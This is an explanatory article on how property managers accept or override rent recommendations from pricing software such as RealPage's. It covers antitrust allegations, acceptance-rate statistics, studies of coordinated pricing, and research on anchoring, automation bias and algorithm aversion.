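# Human acceptance and override of algorithmic price recommendations

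## What does a person do when software recommends a price?

An algorithmic price recommendation is a price that software proposes and that takes effect only if a person, or a setting a person has chosen, approves it. Landlords get these recommendations for apartments, hotels for rooms, fashion retailers for clothes, and Airbnb hosts for nightly rates. Revenue management software prices things that are limited in supply and earn nothing while empty, such as apartments, hotel rooms and airline seats. It forecasts demand and uses the forecast to recommend or set prices.

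A human in the loop is a person who can approve, change or stop an automated decision before it takes effect. The job varies widely. One manager may review every rent in a building each morning, while another may hear about a price only when two colleagues disagree over it. Whether this person provides real oversight depends on their duties and on why the firm or the law requires someone in the role.

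### One apartment's rent over a day

RealPage sells revenue management software to landlords. The US government and ten states sued RealPage and several large landlords, and the amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes in unusual detail how landlords used the software each day. These details are allegations about the software as it worked before the complaint.

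Each night, the software collects data from the landlord's own records (signed leases, applications, vacancies) and, the plaintiffs allege, from the confidential records of competing landlords. For each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in one building), it forecasts how many units will be vacant and how many applications will come in. If actual leasing departs from the forecast, it recommends a new rent. It may also recommend a change when leasing matches the forecast, if rents at comparable buildings have changed. To decide how large the change should be, it estimates a demand curve, which gives the number of leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent.

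Suppose yesterday's rent for a one-bedroom plan was $1,500 and this morning the software recommends $1,540. The property manager has until 9:30 to accept the $1,540, keep the $1,500, or type in another figure. Typing in another figure is an override, because it replaces the software's price with a different one chosen by a person. The software lists keeping yesterday's rent as a separate choice, but the effect is much the same because tenants are never offered the recommended price.

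The person setting the price may have private information, meaning facts the software lacks, such as that building work starts next door on Monday. She has also already seen the software's recommendation of $1,540, and seeing a number tends to pull a person's own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If she enters $1,515, nobody can tell from that figure alone what she would have chosen without seeing the recommendation.

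Her decision then goes to a pricing advisor, an employee of the software vendor who reviews the client's daily pricing decisions. Some landlords use their own RealPage-certified staff instead. Within an hour, the advisor accepts the prices both sides agree on and passes any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, who usually supervises the property manager.

The software then turns the floor plan's rent of $1,515 into a price for each apartment, adjusting for its view, its storey, whether it has a washing machine, and how long it has been vacant. It also sets a price for each combination of move-in date and lease length. If too many leases would expire together in twelve months, it raises the price of a twelve-month lease relative to leases of eleven or thirteen months. Applicants see these prices. Some businesses also apply an overlay, which is an amount added systematically to a price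 that a model or an analyst has produced. For example, a business might add a flat $20 to every approved rent.

An acceptance rate is the share of recommendations after which the final price is within a stated distance of the recommended one, so the rate is hard to interpret without that distance. The manager's $1,515 rent is about 1.6% below the recommendation. It counts as a refusal if the distance is 1% but as an acceptance if it is 2.5%, even though she typed the number herself.

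### Four arrangements

This property manager has to respond every morning. Plenty of firms ask less than that, and the easiest way to compare them is to look at what happens when the person does nothing. In order, from the most human work to the least:

1. The software gives advice, and nothing changes until a person acts on it. Hotel managers receive room prices as recommendations of this kind in a study by Garcia and colleagues, which Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, contrast with their own.
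2. The software's price stands unless a person overrides it. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, algorithms price products by default, and human overrides made up about 7% of daily price observations in the period that Huelden and colleagues examined.
3. A setting called auto-accept approves recommendations without review as long as the change stays within set limits. RealPage's default limits, the Department of Justice alleges, were 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rise from $1,500 to $1,540 could have gone through with nobody looking at it.
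4. In exception-based review, a person sees only the prices that a rule has flagged as unusual. The regional manager in RealPage's routine works in roughly this way, because only the rents in dispute between property manager and pricing advisor go up to that level.

One firm can use several of these at once. In the RealPage example, a property manager looks at the day's recommendations and a regional manager looks at a handful.

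Whether a person must act before a price takes effect changes how to interpret the evidence. If the software only advises, a recommended price is published only when someone acts on it. If the software's price stands by default, an unchanged price may mean that the manager agreed with it, was busy, or never opened the page. Under auto-accept, there may have been no manager involved. Exception-based review depends mostly on the rule that flags prices. If the property manager and the advisor agree on a badly wrong rent, it never reaches the regional manager.

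### What the person is for

People who call for a human in the loop often don't say what the human should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make this complaint about lawmakers in *Humans in the Loop*, and argue that nobody can judge whether a reviewer has improved a system without first naming the reviewer's role. They list nine possible roles, including correcting mistakes, slowing a process down and preserving jobs, and note that one person often fills several at once. For prices, four purposes matter most.

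A person's most obvious role is to catch errors. Software can misinterpret its data or extrapolate too far beyond it, and a person may notice that the resulting rent is absurd. It is less certain how much this review helps. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the whole gap can't be credited to the reviewers, and an error rate of 44% is still bad. The job is also somewhat circular, because firms buy pricing software expecting it to price better than their staff and then ask the staff to spot its mistakes.

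Adding private information is a different task from correcting errors, though the two are easily confused. The software may have handled its data correctly but had no data on, for example, building work next door. Crootof and colleagues call this task situational tailoring. Huelden and colleagues give an example from fashion, where a category manager at Zalando may spot a trend that moves too fast, or is too hard to quantify, for the algorithm to follow. A reviewer who is very poor at finding flaws in a forecast could still be very good at adding such information.

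A third reason is to have someone answerable. When a price turns out to be unlawful or ruinous, owners, customers and courts want to know who approved it. But that person may take the blame without having had control. Crootof and colleagues describe the case of the USS *John McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, which did little to fix the system, and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of it across its destroyers.

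The last purpose is to keep competitors' pricing decisions independent, as competition law expects. If many landlords in one district use the same vendor, and its software draws on data from all of them, each property manager's own judgment is one of the few things that could still keep their decisions separate. This purpose is not among the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list as illustrations rather than a complete set, probably because those roles mostly concern a single system, the people who run it and the people it affects. Independence concerns the relation between one firm's decisions and another's. A rent can therefore be accurate, well informed and approved by a named manager and still result from coordination. Independence also doesn't ensure good pricing, since a manager who overrode recommendations at random would be independent but would set prices badly.

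The same review can therefore succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. The manager who entered $1,515 because of the building work succeeded in adding private information to the price. The software then used her figure to fill in the grid of prices by move-in date and lease length. The Department of Justice alleges that, for landlords who had switched on a setting called market seasonality, this step used confidential data about when competitors' leases would end, whether or not the landlord had accepted the recommendation. If that is right, a landlord with that setting on could override every recommendation and still publish rents shaped by competitors' data.

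### Following too readily and refusing too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow software too readily, even when better information is at hand. The term comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that prompted them to act. On six of 100 events the aid failed to prompt them. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six events on average, against 0.18 for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. These are commission errors. The students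 with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, but they did worse when the aid failed, and a reviewer's job is to catch such failures. In pricing, an omission error would be missing a bad rent because no rule flagged it, and a commission error would be approving a rise in spite of the building work. The effect may not be the same size in pricing, since the students had ten seconds to react to a gauge and a property manager has part of a morning. But Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 more recent studies, find the same tendency in work with AI systems. They conclude that explaining the software's advice is often not enough to overcome the bias, but that getting people to put more effort into checking does reduce it.

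Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting software too readily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named it after running five studies in which people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. One task was to predict how well business students had done on their course, and another was to predict each American state's rank by number of departing air passengers. The model beat the humans in all five studies, and in the air-passenger task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large. People who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Watching a human make mistakes had no such clear effect. Romeo and Conti treat aversion and automation bias as two forms of the same problem, trust that does not match how reliable the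 system is. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools two decades of experiments on consumers, puts the average aversion at about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect that varies a good deal with context. Another pooled analysis, of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Most managers probably think setting a rent does not call for personal treatment, so their preference would depend on how capable they think the software is. In the original experiments, people had to take all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas a property manager can change a single rent by $25 and leave the rest alone. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if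 they can modify its output even slightly. A landlord who lets managers override the software may therefore find that they rely on it more.

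## How often do landlords follow rent-setting software?

Landlords follow somewhat less than half of the rent recommendations from RealPage's software, if following means setting a final rent within 1% of the recommendation. Journalists, an attorney general and RealPage have also given figures of around 90%. Much of the gap is probably because the figures measure different things.

### RealPage's own count

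According to the Department of Justice's amended complaint, RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted when the final price of a floor plan is within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords across the country accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases, on average, between January 2017 and June 2023. The complaint also states that nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

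For the one-bedroom plan with a recommended rent of $1,540, RealPage would count any final price from about $1,525 to $1,555 as an acceptance. The 5% band runs from $1,463 to $1,617, so it would include the price set by a manager who refused the increase and kept yesterday's $1,500. If all three shares cover the same prices, about a quarter of final prices were between 2.5% and 5% away from the recommendation and fewer than 15% were more than 5% away. Managers therefore set few prices far from the recommendation, although they fairly often refused it by RealPage's definition.

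The plaintiffs argue that the 1% count understates the software's influence. It treats a manager who moves most of the way to the recommended rent the same as one who ignores it. According to the complaint, a RealPage employee said the distance between the recommended and final price was a better measure of adoption than a yes or no. The count also covers only floor-plan prices, not the prices the software then works out for each apartment. And it doesn't show how accepted changes add up. If a manager accepts a 2% rise on five days out of ten and keeps the existing rent on the other five, her acceptance rate is 50%, but the rent goes up by about 10%.

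These figures are allegations and may remain so, since the Department of Justice published a proposed settlement with RealPage in December 2025. But RealPage has given a similar acceptance rate. In a statement responding to what it called false claims about its software, RealPage (2024) said that clients accept less than 50% of recommendations for new leases, according to the trade news site Multifamily Dive. The statement covered YieldStar, RealPage's older pricing program, and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). RealPage wanted to show that landlords often reject recommendations, while the plaintiffs would have benefited from a higher acceptance rate. Their agreement makes 40–50% the most dependable acceptance rate for this software.

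### Where the 90% figure came from

The higher figure goes back to October 2022, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica published a report on YieldStar. The report cited former RealPage employees as saying that landlords adopt as many as 90% of the software's recommendations. Ryan Kimura, a former executive who spent three years at RealPage before leaving in 2021, recalled on the record that property staff typically pushed back on about 10–20% of recommendations. He thought this was healthy, and said that managers who approved every rate "basically have a blindfold on". The report gave no band, period or dataset for either figure.

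The claim changed as people repeated it. In a follow-up, ProPublica turned "as many as 90%" into "about 90%". *The Widely Used Algorithm Helping Apartment Landlords Jack Up Rents*, from the property news site Bisnow, says 90% of apartment managers adopt the software's suggestions, which changes the figure from a share of prices to a share of people. In 2023 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., alleged in a lawsuit that landlords kept to the suggested rents more than 90% of the time, as Multifamily Dive reported.

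RealPage had published a similar number itself. Its *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022), from the same month as ProPublica's report, describes it as common and expected for a landlord to follow the software on about 80–95% of pricing decisions. The reasons it gives for the remainder include nearby construction, apartments that are not ready to let, and Hurricane Harvey in 2017, after which many Houston landlords voluntarily capped rents. RealPage cited this rate to show that landlords use their own judgment, and in 2024 it cited a rate below 50% to make the same point.

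| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–95% | Pricing decisions on which a landlord follows the software | RealPage, 2022 | Vendor statement |
| Up to 90% | Recommendations that landlords adopt | Former employees, to ProPublica, 2022 | Press report of what staff recalled |
| Over 90% | How often landlords keep to suggested rents | Attorney general of Washington, D.C., 2023 | Allegation |
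| Under 50% | New-lease recommendations that clients accept | RealPage, 2024 | Vendor statement |
| 40–50% | New-lease prices within 1% of the recommendation | Department of Justice, 2025 | Allegation |
| Nearly 60% | Final prices within 2.5% | Department of Justice, 2025 | Allegation |
| Over 85% | Final prices within 5% | Department of Justice, 2025 | Allegation |

The high and low figures could both be right. Kimura was describing how often staff objected, whereas the 1% count depends on the final rent, which can differ from the recommendation even when no one objects. For example, some landlords use a version of auto-accept that applies as much of a recommended change as their daily limit allows. If the software recommends a 5% rise and the limit is 3%, the final rent is about 1.9% below the recommendation, and RealPage would count that as a refusal.

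The former employees may also have counted prices close to the recommendation as adoptions. More than 85% of final prices were within 5% of the recommendation, close to the share they remembered. The figures may also cover different leases, because the low ones are for new leases only, while the "pricing decisions" in RealPage's 2022 document may include renewals. Without a definition from ProPublica's sources, nobody can tell which explanation is correct. The 90% figure is best treated as a rough impression of how seldom staff objected. The 40–50% figure is a better measure of the rents that applicants saw, because its band, period and lease type are known.

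### Renewals, single landlords and rival software

Property managers have the same three choices for renewals as for new leases, but the 40–50% average excludes renewals. Renewal rents may follow the software less closely, because some landlords set their own cap on increases. The Department of Justice alleges that Camden, a large landlord, raised such a cap in 2020 to match the gains that a competitor, LivCor, was making on renewals.

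The average also doesn't show differences between landlords, some of whom might accept nearly every recommendation and others very few. Landlords evidently have their own policies for accepting recommendations, since the complaint describes Greystar, the country's largest property manager, telling Camden in 2020 how it went about accepting YieldStar's rents.

A case reported by ProPublica shows how hard it can be to classify even one building. Nicole Lott managed a property near Dallas when it began using YieldStar. The software recommended steep increases, and leasing "slowed down to a crawl". She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord then raised rents more gradually. On a 1% count, those months might look like a run of refusals, even though the rent was moving towards the software's figure. Lott later thought the staff had been right in some cases and might have been wrong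 in others.

RealPage's figures don't cover competing software such as Yardi's RENTmaximizer. RealPage's statement that clients accept less than half of recommendations also leaves out Lease Rent Options (LRO), a separate pricing program that RealPage bought in 2017.

### What rents show about compliance

Comparing rents is a way to check whether managers follow the software without relying on acceptance records. If managers routinely ignored it, buildings that adopted it should have charged about the same rents as similar buildings that didn't.

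The most detailed study of this kind is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Calder-Wang and Kim (2026). They used yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for market-rate apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas, a sample that reached 37,216 buildings by the final year. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, managers using the software ran about 25% of the buildings, which contained 34% of the apartments.

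Calder-Wang and Kim first compared rent changes at adopting buildings with changes over the same years at non-adopting buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. During the recession of 2008–2010, adopters charged lower rents than non-adopters and had fewer empty apartments. In the recovery, from about 2014, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Adopters might have differed in other ways, since companies choose whether to buy the software. But the pattern held when Calder-Wang and Kim predicted adoption from how common the software was among other companies in the other cities where a building's manager operated.

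This is good evidence that the recommendations affected actual rents. It also suggests that managers accepted recommended cuts as well as increases, at least during the recession.

Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether landlords using the same software priced as if they were competing. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, adopters charged more and had lower occupancy. Better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so this pattern suggested coordination. Differences in costs could also have produced it, so they built a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments.

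The model gives the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in demand when rents rise by 1%. For a typical single building it was −3.26, and for all the apartment buildings in the data together it was −1.30. A landlord who raises rents alone loses many tenants to other buildings, whereas landlords who raise rents together lose fewer. In the model, each landlord using the software maximises:

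own profit + τ × profits of other landlords using the same software

When τ is 0, landlords compete, and when τ is 1, they maximise their joint profits. Each value implies a different markup, the gap between the rent and the cost of supplying one more apartment. Subtracting the markup from the observed rent gives an implied cost. Calder-Wang and Kim tested which value produced more believable costs. They used features, such as how similar the competing buildings were, that should affect markups but not unexplained changes in cost.

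For 2009–2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation over competition, with a statistic of 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's. Values above 1.96 are significant. The test showed no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For 2018–2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the statistic for full coordination among all their users was 1.48, too low to decide between the models. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to the average adopter's rent in 2019. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year for 4.2 million apartments, although $25 a month for each apartment comes to about $1.26 billion.

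These results don't give an acceptance rate, because the study records which companies used the software and its estimates average over the rents that managers accepted and the ones they changed. Managers who always followed small recommended increases could produce the same $25 as managers who occasionally followed large ones. τ doesn't measure acceptance either. The test also favoured partial coordination over competition, which is consistent with managers following the software only some of the time. Calder-Wang and Kim mention that managers reportedly accept recommended rents 80–90% of the time, but they cite ProPublica, so this isn't independent support for the higher figure.

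A small effect on rents would not show that managers often refused the software's recommendations. An article at PYMNTS, a business news site, draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to suggest that limited space may explain why the $25 effect is so small. Apartment buildings are usually nearly full, so they have little room for tenants who leave a competitor because of a rent increase. They therefore already compete less, and have less to gain from coordinating. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), investigates whether the software could have raised rents by pooling landlords' data, without collusion.

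### The White House estimate

President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) produced a much larger number. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost of coordinated pricing at $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for each apartment priced with RealPage's software, and at $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The CEA considered the total a lower bound because other landlords may raise their rents when RealPage's clients do.

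CEA (2024) explains the method in an appendix. The CEA took the share of apartments using each program from RealPage's own data, average rents from the property website Zillow, and elasticities from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, which were −4.79 for one building and −1.93 for all apartments. If a share s of a city's apartments uses a program, the elasticity facing that group is:

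(1 − s) × (−4.79) + s × (−1.93)

With a share of 20%, this elasticity is about −4.22. A landlord maximising profit sets a markup equal to the rent divided by the size of the elasticity, so a rent of $1,750 implies a markup of about $415 and a cost of about $1,335. A landlord with the same cost who priced alone, facing an elasticity of −4.79, would charge about $1,687. Coordination therefore adds about $63 a month to the rent in this simplified example with one program. With Calder-Wang and Kim's newer elasticities, −3.26 and −1.30, the same steps give about $106.

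The CEA's $70 estimate rests on an assumption about compliance, so it can't be evidence of compliance. The CEA assumed that the rents it observed already reflected coordination, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's work and the Justice Department's allegations that RealPage made recommendations hard to refuse. The calculation uses the share of apartments with the software but doesn't adjust for how often their managers followed it, so for the same rents and number of users, it would give $70 whether managers had accepted 90% of the recommendations or 40%.

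## What does a high acceptance rate show?

An acceptance rate measures how often final prices end up close to recommended ones, not how much the software changed those prices. A manager can accept a recommendation that matches the price she would have set anyway, and a recommendation she rejects can still change her price a lot.

### The weight a manager gives the software

Let h be the price a person would have charged without any recommendation, r the price the software recommends, and p the final price. Then:

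p = h + w(r − h)

Here w is the weight the person gives the software's recommendation. At 0 she ignores it, at 1 she adopts it, and at 0.5 she sets a price halfway between it and her own initial price. A negative weight means she moves away from the recommendation.

The gap between the recommendation and the final price is (1 − w)(r − h). A 1% rule counts the recommendation as accepted if the final price is within 1% of r. If the software recommends $2,000, any rent from $1,980 to $2,020 counts as an acceptance.

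| Rent she would have charged (h) | Weight (w) | Final rent (p) | 1% rule | Change due to the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,990 | 0 | $1,990 | Acceptance | $0 |
| $1,900 | 0.8 | $1,980 | Acceptance | $80 |
| $1,950 | 0 | $1,950 | Rejection | $0 |
| $1,900 | 0.5 | $1,950 | Rejection | $50 |
| $1,500 | 0.9 | $1,950 | Rejection | $450 |

The manager who would have charged $1,990 anyway is recorded as accepting the recommendation, although the software had no influence on her. The one who moves from $1,900 to $1,950 is recorded as rejecting it, although she has closed half the gap. Three of the managers set the same rent of $1,950, but the software's effect on them ranges from nothing to $450. The landlord's records contain r and p but not h, so neither an acceptance nor a rejection identifies w.

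Collecting more days of data doesn't solve this. Suppose one manager ignores the software but happens to set a rent within $20 of its recommendation nine days out of ten, so her acceptance rate is 90%. Without the software, a second manager would always charge $100 less than it recommends, but on seeing the recommendation she moves three-quarters of the way towards it. Each of her rents is $25 below the recommendation, so her acceptance rate is 0%, even though the software has raised every one by $75. If the landlord widened the band to 2.5%, her rate would rise to 100% with no change in the rents she sets.

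### What else moves the rate

Managers may accept most recommendations because most of them are good. Suppose a manager's own estimates of the best rent typically miss by $100 (one standard deviation) and the software's by $50, with errors that are unrelated and lean neither way. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the software a weight of:

w = 100² ÷ (100² + 50²) = 0.8

A manager who follows the software's price recommendations closely may have thought carefully about how far to trust them. But on the morning she learns of building work next door, it would make sense for her to give them much less weight.

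Inattention can also produce a high acceptance rate. A manager who approves every recommendation unread appears to give the recommendations a weight of 1, although she may never have had a price of her own in mind. If a new price takes effect only when someone approves it, inattention can lower the rate instead, because yesterday's rent stays in place.

If a recommended change is small enough, a refusal counts as an acceptance under the rule. For example, if yesterday's rent was $1,985 and the software recommends $2,000, a manager who keeps the rent at $1,985 is still within 1% of the recommendation. A vendor could therefore raise its acceptance rate by recommending smaller changes, even when it had forecast $2,100. The hotel study by Garcia and colleagues concerns software that distorts its recommendations in a related way, to allow for managers' reluctance to change prices.

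The effects of accepting small recommendations also add up, and measuring the software's influence one day at a time can hide this. For example, a manager who would have left a rent at $1,900 might instead approve a 0.8% rise each morning, treating the new rent as her starting point the next day. After seven rises, the rent is about $2,009. Each rise was less than $16, but the rent is now $109 higher than it would have been without the software.

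The manager may also influence the software. Suppose she ignores its recommendations and charges $1,900 every month, while the software moves its recommendation halfway towards her last price each time. It recommends $2,000, then $1,950, $1,925 and about $1,912, which is within 1% of her rent. From the fourth month on, her acceptance rate is 100%, even though she gives the recommendations a weight of 0.

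Real pricing data mix the two directions. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage's software collects signed leases, which reflect both earlier recommendations and earlier human judgement. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) describes how such a loop could work with published estimates of home values, such as Zillow's. If the estimate for a house is too low, the owner or rival bidders will know it, and the house sells for what it is worth. The estimator then treats the difference as local inflation and raises its figures for neighbouring houses. If the estimate is too high, buyers may trust it, and the seller will accept the higher price. Overestimates and underestimates therefore both push later estimates up. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models sellers who combine their own prior valuation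 with a machine-learning price, much as in the weight model, and whose valuations then affect sale prices. These models are theoretical, so they show that a loop is possible but not how large it is.

### Anchoring in property valuation

Anchoring can push w above the level that the quality of a recommendation deserves. A common way to measure it is to show some people a high number and others a low one, at random, before they estimate a price. The two groups would on average have given the same h, so it cancels out:

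w = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a field experiment with professional estate agents and students, found an index of 67% for the agents, or a weight of 0.67. At that level, two groups of agents who saw anchors $40,000 apart would give estimates about $26,800 apart. This is a large effect for professionals, but it may not all be a mistake, since the agents may have treated the anchor as a hint about the home's value.

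A rent recommendation is an anchor that contains useful information, and people can give even useful information too much weight. *Fooling with facts* (2019) collected 13,000 predictions through a mobile app in an experiment where the anchors were relevant facts and users had to "pay" to unlock the second one. The facts influenced people's predictions too much, regardless of how engaged the users were or how well they had predicted before.

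The influence of a recommended price also depends on how precise it is. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, more precise prices influence amateurs more strongly, but a very precise one, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts. A manager might therefore give a recommendation of $2,013 a different weight from one of $2,000.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 1,250 people to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, a task closer to a property manager's. Most saw a statistical model's price before giving their own, while a comparison group of 252 had no model. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

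That formula overprices apartments that have more bathrooms than their size warrants. The model priced an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, but would have priced it at $816,000 with one bathroom. People who saw the model's price gave higher estimates than people who had no model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring. People with the model also gave higher estimates for a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, and their estimates were further from its sale price. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's price were more accurate than people who didn't, and they would have been more accurate still if they had copied it.

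In a later experiment with 1,000 new participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the weight for each person. Participants first estimated the prices of twelve apartments without knowing that a model was coming. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final answer. The measure, which researchers call weight of advice, is:

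|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

This measure equals w when a person moves towards the model's price. Because the formula ignores direction, someone who moves away from the model's price also gets a positive score. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's price, so the researchers left out those cases, which give no evidence of how far the person would have moved if the two prices had differed.

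The weight participants gave to the recommended price did not differ significantly between a simple model whose workings they could see and an opaque one that used eight features of each apartment. It also did not differ significantly when the researchers attributed the opaque model's prices to a "human expert". By the end, participants had seen a dozen of these prices, and that experience may have mattered more to them than the label.

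People also change their minds without any advice, so some of the changes they make after seeing a model's price may not be due to the model. In *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024), 643 people estimated the prices of 30 apartments from the same neighbourhood and then reviewed their answers, using one of five procedures assigned at random. People who simply looked again changed 29% of their estimates, while those who saw a model's price during the review changed 67%. The average change, counting estimates left alone, was $65,461 for the first group and $179,096 for the second.

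In this case, the advice reduced the average error by $104,863, whereas looking again without advice brought no significant improvement. The advice also made people's estimates more alike, reducing their average distance from the group's mean by $122,188. The weight model predicts this, because if two people see the same recommendation and both give it a weight of 0.8, estimates that started $100 apart end up $20 apart. A firm of appraisers would welcome more consistent estimates. But if competing landlords' recommendations move together, their rents will also become more alike, even if each landlord adjusts every recommendation.

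The dollar amounts in these two studies wouldn't apply to rents, because the participants were recruited online for small payments, estimated sale prices, and didn't have a building to fill with tenants.

### Measuring the software's influence

A landlord can find w by having managers write down a price before they see the recommendation. This measures h directly, but experienced managers can often guess what the software will recommend. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran into this problem in a pilot that collected first estimates one apartment at a time. People who had been working with the simple, visible model gave first estimates closer to its price before seeing that price, probably because they had learned its rates per bathroom and per square foot. A manager who has used the same software for two years may have learned much more, so the h she writes down already includes some of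 the software's influence, and the measured w would miss that part.

Writing down a price can also change the decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that their participants' first estimates may have acted as anchors for their final ones. A manager who has written down $1,900 may move less toward the recommendation than she normally would.

Hiding the recommendations in randomly chosen buildings would give a baseline for the acceptance rate without asking managers for a price. The software would still calculate each recommendation, so it could be compared with the rent managers set without seeing it. Hiding recommendations on some days instead would be less reliable, since managers remember yesterday's figure. Suppose 45% of rents are within 1% of the recommendation when managers can see it, and 35% are when they can't. Most of the agreement in that 45% would have happened anyway.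 RealPage's national average acceptance rate of 40–50% has no such baseline. Comparing average rents between the two groups of buildings would also help, but it could miss the software's influence if it pushed some rents up and others down by similar amounts.

Shifting recommendations at random measures w directly. If the software adds $20 to a random selection of recommendations and the final rents on those average $14 higher than the rest, w is 0.7. As with the anchoring index, h cancels out. This works only if the landlord records final rents in dollars, because a yes-or-no count misses most of the change in rents. A small shift limits the harm to tenants and owners, but the result may not apply to large shifts. *Fooling with facts* builds on earlier work suggesting that an anchor's effect reaches a limit as the anchor becomes extreme.

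A firm that can't run an experiment can still measure the distance between recommended and final prices, which is the measure the RealPage employee preferred. It captures partial moves toward the recommendation, which a count of acceptances leaves out. But a small distance can mean either that the person setting the price gave the software a lot of weight or that she already had a similar price in mind. Checking whether rents rise on the days when recommendations rise doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because stronger demand would raise both rents and recommendations.

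### Rubber-stamping and independence

A high acceptance rate alone can't prove rubber-stamping, meaning approval without any real assessment, though critics of automated pricing often treat it as proof. The manager who would have charged $1,990 anyway has a high rate, and so does the one who has worked out that the software's recommendation should get a weight of 0.8. They would differ from a rubber-stamper in how they respond to bad recommendations, but an acceptance rate combines responses to good and bad ones. A rate near 100% is still a reason to check, especially if managers have private information that should sometimes lead them to refuse.

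A low acceptance rate doesn't prove independence either. The manager who always stops $25 short of the recommendation has a rate of 0%, yet she closes three-quarters of the gap between her own price and the software's. RealPage's rate of under 50% is compatible with landlords giving its recommendations a lot of weight, little weight, or weights that vary widely from one landlord to the next.

People who refuse recommendations can also end up setting different prices than they would have if the software had never existed. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this with 300 people in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Pairs of participants acted as competing sellers and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers bought from the cheaper seller and would pay no more than 4. A third of the participants set prices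 unaided. Another third could choose, at the start of each of five games, to receive recommendations, which they could override in any round. The rest could choose to let the algorithm set all their prices for a game.

The algorithm had learned to collude. It recommended a price of 4 as long as both sellers charged 4. If one undercut the other, it recommended 1 until both had charged 1, and then went back to 4. Two sellers who always followed it would have split the market at the highest price buyers would pay.

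When the algorithm recommended 4, sellers followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. This acceptance rate does not show that the algorithm raised prices overall. In the opening round of the first game, buyers paid more with recommendations, about 3.3 on average compared with 2.4 without an algorithm, but prices in the group with recommendations soon fell. Over all rounds of that game, buyers paid about 2.1 with recommendations and 2.5 without. The gap was wider in the last game, at about 2.2 with recommendations and 3.1 without.

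Normann and colleagues attribute this to the overrides. Sellers often undercut the recommended price of 4, and the algorithm then recommended 1. Many refused to go that low, charging more than 1 in 32–43% of cases. The algorithm recommended 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1, so these refusals prolonged the low recommendations. Meanwhile, sellers without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high. Sellers who overrode the software used their own judgement, but its earlier recommendations had already changed the market.

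A game with two sellers and six possible prices can't predict what software does to rents, and Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates for apartments point to higher prices. But the same difficulty arises with real landlords. A manager might give her own software's recommendations a weight of 0 and still charge more because of the software, if the building across the street follows its recommendations and she bases her rents partly on that building's.

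## How does software make accepting a price easier than refusing it?

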